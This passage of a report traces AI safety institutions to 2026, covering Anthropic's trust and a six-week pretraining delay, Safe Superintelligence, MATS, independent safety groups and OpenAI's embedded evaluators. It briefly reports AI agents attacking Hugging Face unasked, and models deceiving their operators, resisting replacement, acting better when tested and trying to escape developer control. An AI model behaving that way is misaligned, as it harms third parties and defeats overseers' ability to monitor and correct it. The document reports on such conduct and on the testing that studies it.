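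Public benefit corporation status mostly permits directors to put a public purpose ahead of profit, rather than forcing them to. If they held back a profitable model, they could cite that purpose in their defence. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for neglecting it, and shareholders are the people most likely to profit from the neglect.

Anthropic did not think this was enough, as it explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, so it set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes how the trustees gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman advised Anthropic on the trust as its outside lawyers.

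The S-1 sets out how votes would be divided once the company was public:

| Share class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Ordinary shareholders | One vote per share |
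| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters only |

Outside investors therefore cannot outvote the founders, even together. The trust is a weaker check on the founders. Before Anthropic published these details, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that the terms for doing so were not public. Zvi Mowshowitz read the full filing and concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left.

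If that reading is right, the structure protects Anthropic's mission from investors much better than from Anthropic's own leaders. OpenAI's first board had the same weakness, but Anthropic's founders would need their employees' support to override the trust.

### From donors to Amazon and Google

Anthropic's first investors were mostly people who already cared about AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped found two of the early institutes, led a $124 million round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also took part. The round was about 70 times AI Impacts' estimate of the entire field's spending in 2014. Anthropic said the money was for building more reliable and general AI systems, so the founders were open with these investors about planning to build AI as well as study it.

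Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's next funding round in April 2022, which raised $580 million, about $500 million of it from FTX. He was then one of the largest donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many of AI safety's early staff and funders came from that movement. FTX went bankrupt seven months later and its grant fund closed. In 2024, FTX's administrators sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers.

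Google had invested about $300 million in Anthropic by early 2023, and that October it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024. Both companies sell Anthropic computing power, so some of the money was likely to come back to them. By October 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz. The rounds led by Tallinn and Bankman-Fried account for 0.5 per cent of that.

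Those two rounds mattered more than their size suggests, because they paid for nearly two years of work before Anthropic had a public product. But donors could not have paid for the roughly $800 billion of computing power that Anthropic has since committed to buying, which only a company with enormous sales could afford. Mowshowitz adds that the plan Anthropic presented to investors relies on "closing the loop" (using AI to build better AI), and that Anthropic told them it would lose to its rivals without this.

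### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, days before the company dissolved Superalignment, the team he had helped lead. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, describes SSI as having one goal, one product and one roadmap. The company would not release a stream of products or chase benchmark scores, an approach its founders called scaling "in peace".

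Sutskever said at SSI's launch that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. Without customers, SSI avoids the pressure to rush out a model for them, which Anthropic accepted, but it still faces competition. In the same launch statement, the founders promised to advance AI's capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead.

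Investors gave SSI $1 billion in September 2024 on the strength of this promise, and another $2 billion in 2025, when they valued it at $32 billion. Gross left for Meta that summer, after Meta had tried to buy the company, and Sutskever became chief executive. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, took a substantial stake in July 2026, when SSI still had no product. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) puts the investment at $5 billion. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI planned to use the money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months.

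SSI then seemed close to its first release. Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, had said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model in August. Late that month, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also reported that a product might be near, and put SSI's total funding at $7 billion. Releasing a model would depart from the company's original promise unless the model were itself a safe superintelligence. Sutskever had already given two reasons for such a change in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, saying that development might take longer than expected and that there was value in letting the world see powerful AI in use before it became overwhelming.

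Sutskever's reasons are sensible, but they weaken the case for a separate company that works in seclusion. SSI published no research in its first two years, so outsiders could neither learn from its safety work nor check that safety was ahead of capabilities. Secrecy keeps SSI's methods from competitors, but secret safety methods can protect people only from the company's own models, and people have to trust Sutskever that SSI's methods do this.

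Sutskever does not think one careful company is enough. In the month Nvidia invested, he added a comment to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress. He wrote that people need to build those tools before they need them. Supporting this effort is consistent with accepting money to develop AI faster, but doing both suggests that he expected the race to continue.

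### The argument for taking part

Anthropic's founders have made the case for building advanced AI in roughly these steps:

1. Many companies and countries can build advanced AI, so it will arrive whether or not the most worried researchers take part.
2. Safety researchers need to work with the strongest models, which are extremely expensive to build.
3. A leading company can get others to adopt safer practices, through its published research, its hiring and its example.

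A careful company therefore reduces overall risk by existing. SSI's founders seem to accept the first two steps but have so far done little that fits the third.

The claim that advanced AI will arrive regardless of what any one company does is hard to deny in 2026. Several American companies are within months of each other, and Chinese developers are not far behind. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its researchers would have offers from competitors within days. But the timing is still uncertain, and a few years could make a large difference to how well people prepare. The claim is also partly self-fulfilling. Altman used it to justify founding OpenAI, and each new company that acts on it adds another developer that could continue if the others stopped.

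The claim that safety research needs strong models has better support. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any serious way. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" for alignment research. In 2026, AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, which gave researchers real examples of misbehaviour they had previously had to imagine.

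This is a better reason to have access to strong models than to own a company that builds them. If other companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that Anthropic has promised, safety researchers will no longer have to work for a developer to study its best systems, though no company offered such access in 2021. If, as the bacteria comparison suggests, models before 2023 were too simple to teach researchers much about the worst dangers, Anthropic also had less to gain from building the strongest ones in 2021 and 2022. But the comparison is probably too strong, because RLHF came from work on far weaker systems.

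Amodei calls the influence of a good example the "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. In his November essay, he writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice once a few people have mentioned it. This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and expensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei is also the only witness to most of these conversations.

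OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, which is some evidence that he is right. But governments were also pressing for such rules at the time, so Anthropic's influence wasn't the only cause. In September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against the idea two days earlier. However, agreeing in public is easy, and a company can copy a rival's published rules without taking the same care over safety.

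Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can influence the others in these ways without being in first place, though less powerfully. This matters because, if the critics are right, competing for first place does the most harm.

### Did the founders speed up the race?

Critics say that each new developer, however careful, gives the others a reason to hurry. Their best evidence comes from before Anthropic existed, when its founders were building GPT-2 and GPT-3.

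Safety research was one reason they built those models. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted to move human feedback beyond teaching simulated backflips, to a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. OpenAI's first GPT model was too limited for this, so his researchers helped to train larger ones. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao reports that Amodei then argued for scaling up as fast as possible without releasing the models immediately, so that OpenAI would gain a lead and could use the time to make them safe. Some colleagues preferred to increase model size gradually, but he wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once.

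In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Amodei and six colleagues published their findings on what larger models gain. They measured a model's loss, a number that shows how badly it predicts the next piece of text. When they used computing power C as efficiently as possible, the loss L followed a simple rule:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. That is a small improvement for a large expense, but the rule held over many orders of magnitude. A company could now estimate how much better a model would be before paying for it, which made very large investments easier to justify. The founders published the rule, so any competitor could use it.

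GPT-3 followed that May, with ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its kind. In Hao's account, it prompted Jeff Dean to urge researchers at Google to pool their computing power for one giant model, but he could not persuade the company's leaders until ChatGPT frightened them two and a half years later. DeepMind also responded by putting more resources into language models, while researchers at Meta asked for more and did not get them. Hao concludes that neither Silicon Valley nor China would have spent so much so early without OpenAI's example.

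If OpenAI had not built GPT-3, another company would probably have trained a model of that size within a year or two. Google had invented the transformer, the design on which GPT-3 is based, and had trained a language model with 11 billion parameters by October 2019. Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. But losing even a year or two matters a lot if the aim is to have more time for safety. The lead that Amodei wanted also did not last long enough to help much with that aim.

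Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it, partly because it did not want to speed up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. According to an article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in *The Atlantic* (2023), OpenAI's leaders hurried to launch it after hearing rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic sped up the race even without releasing anything, because OpenAI took it seriously as a rival.

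Amodei concedes in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has made many mistakes. He argues that the benefits have been larger, and that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic draws other companies into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. This is a poor exchange if, as he believes, even the best company's practices are far from adequate.

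The disagreement is easier to see with some numbers. One reader defended Anthropic in the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose, he wrote, that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Then it would be a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone. But this leaves out the effect of Anthropic's presence on everyone else. Let f be the chance that the careful company gets there first, p and q the chances of a good outcome under it and under a competitor, and d the amount by which a faster race lowers both. Taking part changes the overall chance of a good outcome by

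f(p − q) − d

If f is one in three, the first term is a third of 20 percentage points, or about 6.7. Anthropic should then take part only if d, the harm from the extra hurry, is less than 6.7 points. Nobody can measure d, and people who found AI companies have a strong incentive to think it is small.

Amodei would object that the formula leaves out his main point, the extra benefit, r, that he is counting on from better practices at every other company. He writes that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. With r included, taking part is worthwhile if f(p − q) + r is greater than d. His case therefore depends a great deal on whether competitors copy Anthropic's caution as readily as they copy its models. *Pacing the Frontier* describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone, which suggests that caution is harder to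 spread than models.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic tested that pressure in November 2026, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, using a great deal of computing power. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. No incident had prompted the delay, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei was willing to extend it.

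Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. That is over twice the 40 safety researchers listed there in the 2025 headcount. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

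The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put these measures into its model of how quickly AI could automate AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of that time. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. Its staff can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the model they start in January should be better than one they would have started in November.

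The waiting periods have a larger effect in the model because they apply to every new system. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model separately to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
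|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Even the longer wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures assume the waiting period stays in force throughout the years of fastest progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The figures also come from a single model of something that has never happened, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

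Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, it would be giving up almost half its lead, but dangerous AI would arrive at nearly the same time.

The two-to-three-day estimate measures only how the delay changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. The delay could still be useful, because its stated purpose was to make one model safer and harder to steal. If the extra six weeks prevented a theft of the weights, that could matter far more than a difference of a few days. The estimate also assumes that Anthropic postpones one training run and continues its research, so it can't show how much the company's existence has affected the speed of the race.

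The delay is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept some commercial risk for safety. In October, on Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the company told investors that, apart from bringing in outside evaluators, slowing down would require the whole industry to act together. A month later, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, it delayed a model alone. The delay may have cost Anthropic little, though. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a later issue of the newsletter, that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors either did not expect the delay to cost much or thought that a reputation for caution was worth having.

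Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic's outside evaluators could answer this if they can see its earlier schedules and are free to publish what they find.

Some critics think the measures are too small, whatever their motive. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland welcomes the steps but wants governments and companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a long slowdown with China. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not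 build advanced AI first.

The small modelled effect supports Amodei's claim that one company cannot slow the field much by itself, and so supports the case for common rules. It also helps the other side, because it means Anthropic's restraint will do little to delay dangerous AI unless its competitors follow. If OpenAI or Google postponed a training run in response, that would be much stronger evidence for the Race to the Top than their leaders' public agreement in September.

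## Why did independent safety organisations multiply after 2020?

Founders set up 15 technical safety organisations in 2024 alone, according to the 2025 headcount. Many people who worried about AI could start a nonprofit with five staff, even though few could raise the money to start another Anthropic. By then, outsiders could experiment on capable language models, training programmes were producing people who could lead research, and AI companies and governments had begun to ask for outside tests. These conditions were new, whereas worry about superintelligence was more than a decade old and so cannot explain the timing.

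### Models that outsiders could study

Researchers at CoRe Safe AI, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describe early safety work as either practical, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, or theoretical and about systems that did not yet exist. A small group worried about superintelligence therefore had little to experiment on. That changed in 2020, when OpenAI began to sell access to GPT-3. From 2023, Meta and others released strong models that anyone could download. These matter most for interpretability research, because customers who pay to use a company's model normally cannot see its internal workings.

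Experiments on an existing model cost far less than training a new one. The training programme MATS gives each fellow $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that by early 2025 technical safety research had enough useful directions and was short only of money and people.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers point out that cheap experiments also carry a risk, because people who study only today's systems may miss problems that will appear in later ones.

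### MATS and the supply of founders

MATS began as a side project of students linked to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Coefficient Giving gave the project $250,000 in 2019. In the winter of 2021–22, MATS had five fellows in its first group and no permanent full-time staff. Kidd, writing for MATS, says it now supports 100 fellows twice a year. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to about 120 of about 2,200 applicants (5.5%).

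Fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor, often from an AI company or an established safety organisation. They receive a $15,000 stipend, housing and meals, and about three-quarters stay on for another 6 to 12 months. By the end they usually have research to show donors, and they know people who might join them.

MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training. MATS had 446 fellows by early 2026, so that would be at most about 45 people. The number of organisations must be smaller, because some alumni founded one together and Kidd's version of the figure also includes people who founded teams. But even 20 would be a lot in a field with 66 active technical organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says in a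 MATS recruitment notice that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS."

MATS also reports that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety, but this share is uncertain. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024) reported that 78% of survey respondents were working on alignment, but only 72 people had replied, 46% of those who had attended the first four programmes. The true share could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Alumni who stayed in the field probably had more reason to answer, so the true share is likely to be somewhat below 78%.

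It's harder to say how many of them would have entered the field anyway, because MATS rejects about 95% of applicants and so picks people who already have good prospects. In a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, 32 credited MATS with improving their research skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a reference from a mentor. In its own analysis, MATS treats these results as an upper bound on the programme's effect, since successful alumni were more likely to reply. Contacts and references could still matter a great deal to a new founder, because donors have little else to judge a new organisation by.

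Berger presents MATS as an example of how small early grants can produce good results. He heads its main funder, so he has an interest in that conclusion, and he discloses that his wife works there. MATS alumni also make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at the large AI companies, so the programme has helped both the independent organisations and their strongest competitors for staff.

### Who founded the new organisations?

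| Organisation | Founders and their previous posts | Form | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016 | Stuart Russell, professor at Berkeley | University centre | Steer AI research towards provably beneficial systems |
| Redwood Research, 2021 | Buck Shlegeris, researcher at MIRI, and others | Nonprofit | Reduce the risk from misaligned AI |
| Alignment Research Center, 2021 | Paul Christiano, head of a safety team at OpenAI | Nonprofit | Align future AI systems with human interests |
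| Center for AI Safety, 2022 | Dan Hendrycks, doctoral student at Berkeley, and Oliver Zhang | Nonprofit | Reduce society-wide risks from AI |
| FAR.AI, 2022 | Adam Gleave, doctoral student under Russell, and Karl Berzins | Nonprofit | Make AI trustworthy and beneficial |
| METR, 2023 | Beth Barnes, head of testing at the Alignment Research Center | Nonprofit | Publish evidence about AI's abilities and risks |
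| Apollo Research, 2023 | Marius Hobbhahn, doctoral student and MATS fellow, and others | Nonprofit, then a company from 2026 | Reduce extreme risks from the most advanced AI |
| Goodfire, 2024 | Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, from a recruitment start-up, and Tom McGrath, from Google DeepMind | Venture-backed company | Understand and shape how models work inside |
| Transluce, 2024 | Jacob Steinhardt, professor at Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, researcher at MIT | Nonprofit | Improve public understanding and oversight of AI |
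| LawZero, 2025 | Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the Mila institute in Montreal | Nonprofit | Build AI that is safe by design |

The founders came from a small community. People at Berkeley started four of the ten organisations, and Barnes had worked at OpenAI before she joined Christiano. Most founders thought the AI companies were doing some safety work but would neglect a particular kind.

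The founders had different aims. Russell wanted to change the basic design of AI so that machines would stay uncertain about what people want and not chase a badly chosen goal, as the boat in the video game CoastRunners did. Christiano left OpenAI to work on theory. Shlegeris and his colleagues wanted to run experiments on real models with future dangers in mind, which few groups outside the AI companies did in 2021. Gleave was interested in research that was too expensive for a university group but not profitable enough for a company. Hendrycks wanted more academics to work on safety, and his centre gives them free use of its computing cluster.

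Later founders worried more about trust. Hobbhahn feared that models would learn to hide their aims from their developers. Steinhardt, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Schwettmann wanted to give outsiders tools for examining models, so that the public would not have to rely on the companies' own tests. Bengio, a Turing Award winner, was alarmed by experiments in which models deceived people or tried to avoid replacement. He wanted to develop a less dangerous kind of AI away from commercial pressure. Goodfire's founders expected that businesses would pay to understand their models.

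Founding a nonprofit is better evidence of concern about AI than founding a company that builds it. Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at large AI companies. A nonprofit founder gives up that money and has no shares to sell later. But founders get to pursue their own ideas and run their own teams, which many researchers want for its own sake.

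### The demand for outside tests

Barnes's team tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release in 2023, while it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. It then separated and became METR. The group also developed an early version of the idea behind safety frameworks. Many AI companies later adopted the idea, so METR helped create rules that called for more tests like its own.

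Governments also wanted AI models tested. Apollo Research opened in May 2023. For Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, it built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure deceived the people it worked for. Apollo Research (2024) reports that the BBC and Bloomberg covered the result. METR now has a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office and a partnership with the UK AI Security Institute.

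Outside testing can give a company public accountability that it cannot provide by itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants this accountability but cannot publish everything, because some details would help criminals or competitors. An outsider can examine those details in private and publish only the conclusion. Apollo Research adds that an outside group can build up rare expertise, such as how to detect scheming, and use it at several companies.

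Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Some had less than a week, and others more than 20 working days. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the group gives several reasons why this is too late:

- A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the model could do serious damage in that time.
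- The danger depends partly on how well the company monitors its models, and nobody can learn that by testing a model alone.
- A model may behave better because it recognises that someone is testing it.

These points became much harder to ignore in 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The attack happened at a stage of development that tests of the finished model could not have covered. METR took part in the investigation. In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic made a similar commitment and began giving METR that access in October.

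According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), the White House favoured outside testers because officials preferred that the industry police itself and Congress was unlikely to act quickly. Evaluators, defence contractors and start-ups then competed to become the testers that everyone would accept.

### Can evaluators be independent of the companies they test?

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company.

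| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to escape their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks, with no payment and no published results on unreleased models |
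| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

This is less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff and none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

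The terms also let OpenAI influence what the public learns. It approves the Transluce staff who take part, and it can ask them to remove confidential information from their report. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

The evaluators negotiated some protection. OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and Transluce will list the access it asked for and did not get. Transluce will also give an unredacted report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits as an essential part of the agreement. This right gives OpenAI a reason to avoid refusals, but readers will learn only that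 something is missing, not how serious it is.

Critics say that evaluators depend too much on the companies they test. The three groups that will do most of the independent checking at OpenAI handle funding differently. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo Research generally asks the companies it tests to pay a market rate. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from tests of its models.

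Apollo's approach resembles financial auditing, in which companies pay the firms that check their accounts. But the law requires listed companies to have an auditor, while an AI company can usually decline to renew its agreement with an evaluator it dislikes. The evaluator then loses its access whether or not it was being paid, so control over access gives a company more power over an evaluator than payment does. METR has been careful not to overstate its role, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that the organisation never meant to claim that it had audited a company or provided meaningful oversight.

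Personal ties are another concern. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano, who founded the organisation from which METR separated and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says he joined the board after the investigation had finished. That makes bias there less likely, but the tie is still a conflict of interest in any future work on OpenAI. Curi also reports the companies' reply that the field has always been small and that their former employees are well suited to test models. Both points are true, and both make such conflicts hard to avoid.

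The best evidence of evaluators' independence is what they publish. For its first Frontier Risk Report in 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could disclose, but did not control its conclusions. In November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was speeding up its own research with AI. NPR reports that the findings worried researchers and led to calls for new regulation. Anthropic could have foreseen this reaction when it gave METR access. This one case doesn't show that every company would tolerate an awkward report.

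More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for AI companies to use several evaluators, each with full editorial control. Under its conditions, the companies should not own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings.

Goodfire looks like the least independent of OpenAI's four evaluators by these standards. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, has invested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's help may still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public has less reason to treat it as a check on the company.

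All these arrangements are voluntary. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts are good but depend on goodwill, which he does not think is enough.

### Nonprofit, university or company?

A nonprofit can investigate things that nobody will pay to know, including bad news about AI companies, but it has difficulty matching those companies' pay. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, but these don't include shares, which have made many AI company employees rich. Nonprofits also depend on donors for computing power, or on free access from the companies they study.

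University centres have the most freedom to work on distant problems, and professors with tenure can criticise companies without risking their jobs. But the centres are usually short of computing power, and much of their research depends on students who soon leave. They can also still depend on the field's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, which funds CoRe Safe AI as well as MATS. A university can also close a centre that still has money, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute.

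Venture-backed companies can offer shares and raise large sums quickly. In January 2026, Apollo left its nonprofit sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic also uses. Apollo Research (2026) says it did so because demand for its tests was growing, it doubted that a nonprofit could grow fast enough to meet that demand, and it wanted to sell tools that monitor AI agents as they write code. Apollo bought its intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer.

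To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of three board seats for a director independent of both the company and its investors. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project. A second independent director will join if the board grows to six. These directors may put the mission ahead of profit, but the other directors will hold two-thirds of the seats and can outvote them.

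Apollo's product also creates a new conflict of interest. The best customers for its monitoring tools would be companies that build or use advanced agents, including some whose models Apollo tests. If Apollo sold its tools on a large scale to a company whose models it tests, it would no longer meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition about other business.

Access to unreleased models depends more on an organisation's reputation and security than on its legal form. OpenAI chose two nonprofits and two companies for its pilot. A university group with visiting students and an open network would find it harder to reassure a company worried about theft.

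### Closures and changes of course

Few independent safety organisations seem to have closed. Three of the 69 rows in the technical table of the 2025 headcount were for organisations no longer active. The real number is probably higher, because small groups that shut down years ago are hard to find. More organisations have survived by changing what they do.

Some organisations changed focus because their research disappointed them or the dangers looked different. Redwood moved from interpretability to AI control, which means safeguards against hostile models. METR used to measure mainly what AI agents can do. It now also studies whether they might do things nobody intended and whether anyone would notice. MIRI writes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", and it has given up most of its technical research for public campaigning.

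Other organisations changed to reach a new audience or raise money faster. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) set up a Frontier Security Institute in June 2026 to connect AI developers with American defence and security agencies. CAIS (2026) announced the same day that Devin Kim, an early employee of xAI, would be its new president.

Luthien, a small nonprofit that works on coding agents, became a public benefit corporation because it had joined a start-up programme open only to for-profit companies. It complained that grants arrived too slowly for a fast-moving market, and it was still waiting for the American tax authorities to approve its charitable status. Founders can choose a commercial form for practical reasons and still care about the mission, but they will find it harder to change back once they have investors.

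### The new institutes of 2026

Most of the organisations founded between 2021 and 2024 study AI by experiment. In 2026, several prominent researchers started institutes because they thought experiments would never be enough.

The largest is Resolution, which launched in June under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, head of research at Timaeus, lead a founding team of seven. They aim to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, compared with 50 at the UK AI Security Institute in the 2025 headcount.

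Resolution's founders argue that safety work at the AI companies is mostly reactive. They say the companies find bad behaviour in tests and train it away, which gives them no principled reason to expect good behaviour in situations they cannot test. Resolution will look for such reasons in mathematical theory, backed by experiments. Its founders also think company research has settled on too few approaches, because urgent problems with current models draw people away from longer-term problems. If they find that alignment is very hard, they want to be free to say so loudly.

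They did not think the existing nonprofits could do this either. No small theoretical group has yet changed how companies build their most advanced models. If superintelligence is a few years away, groups that exchange ideas every six months will do so only a handful of times before it arrives, while people in one building can do so daily. A large institute can also afford the security that a company may demand before sharing an unreleased model. Although Resolution is independent, it will still need the companies' cooperation.

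Resolution's plan relies on AI to do much of the research. Irving and his colleagues think AI agents are now good enough at mathematics and programming to speed up theoretical work greatly. They also think theory helps people catch the agents' mistakes, because a result has to survive both a proof and an experiment. They admit that their proofs will describe simplified systems rather than real neural networks, that every one of their approaches could fail, and that automation may not work in time. Like Safe Superintelligence, Resolution is a gamble, but it is more open because it plans to publish most of its work.

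Cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in August with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to join them. RESI says that tests are crucial for finding failures but cannot show that a whole class of failures is absent.

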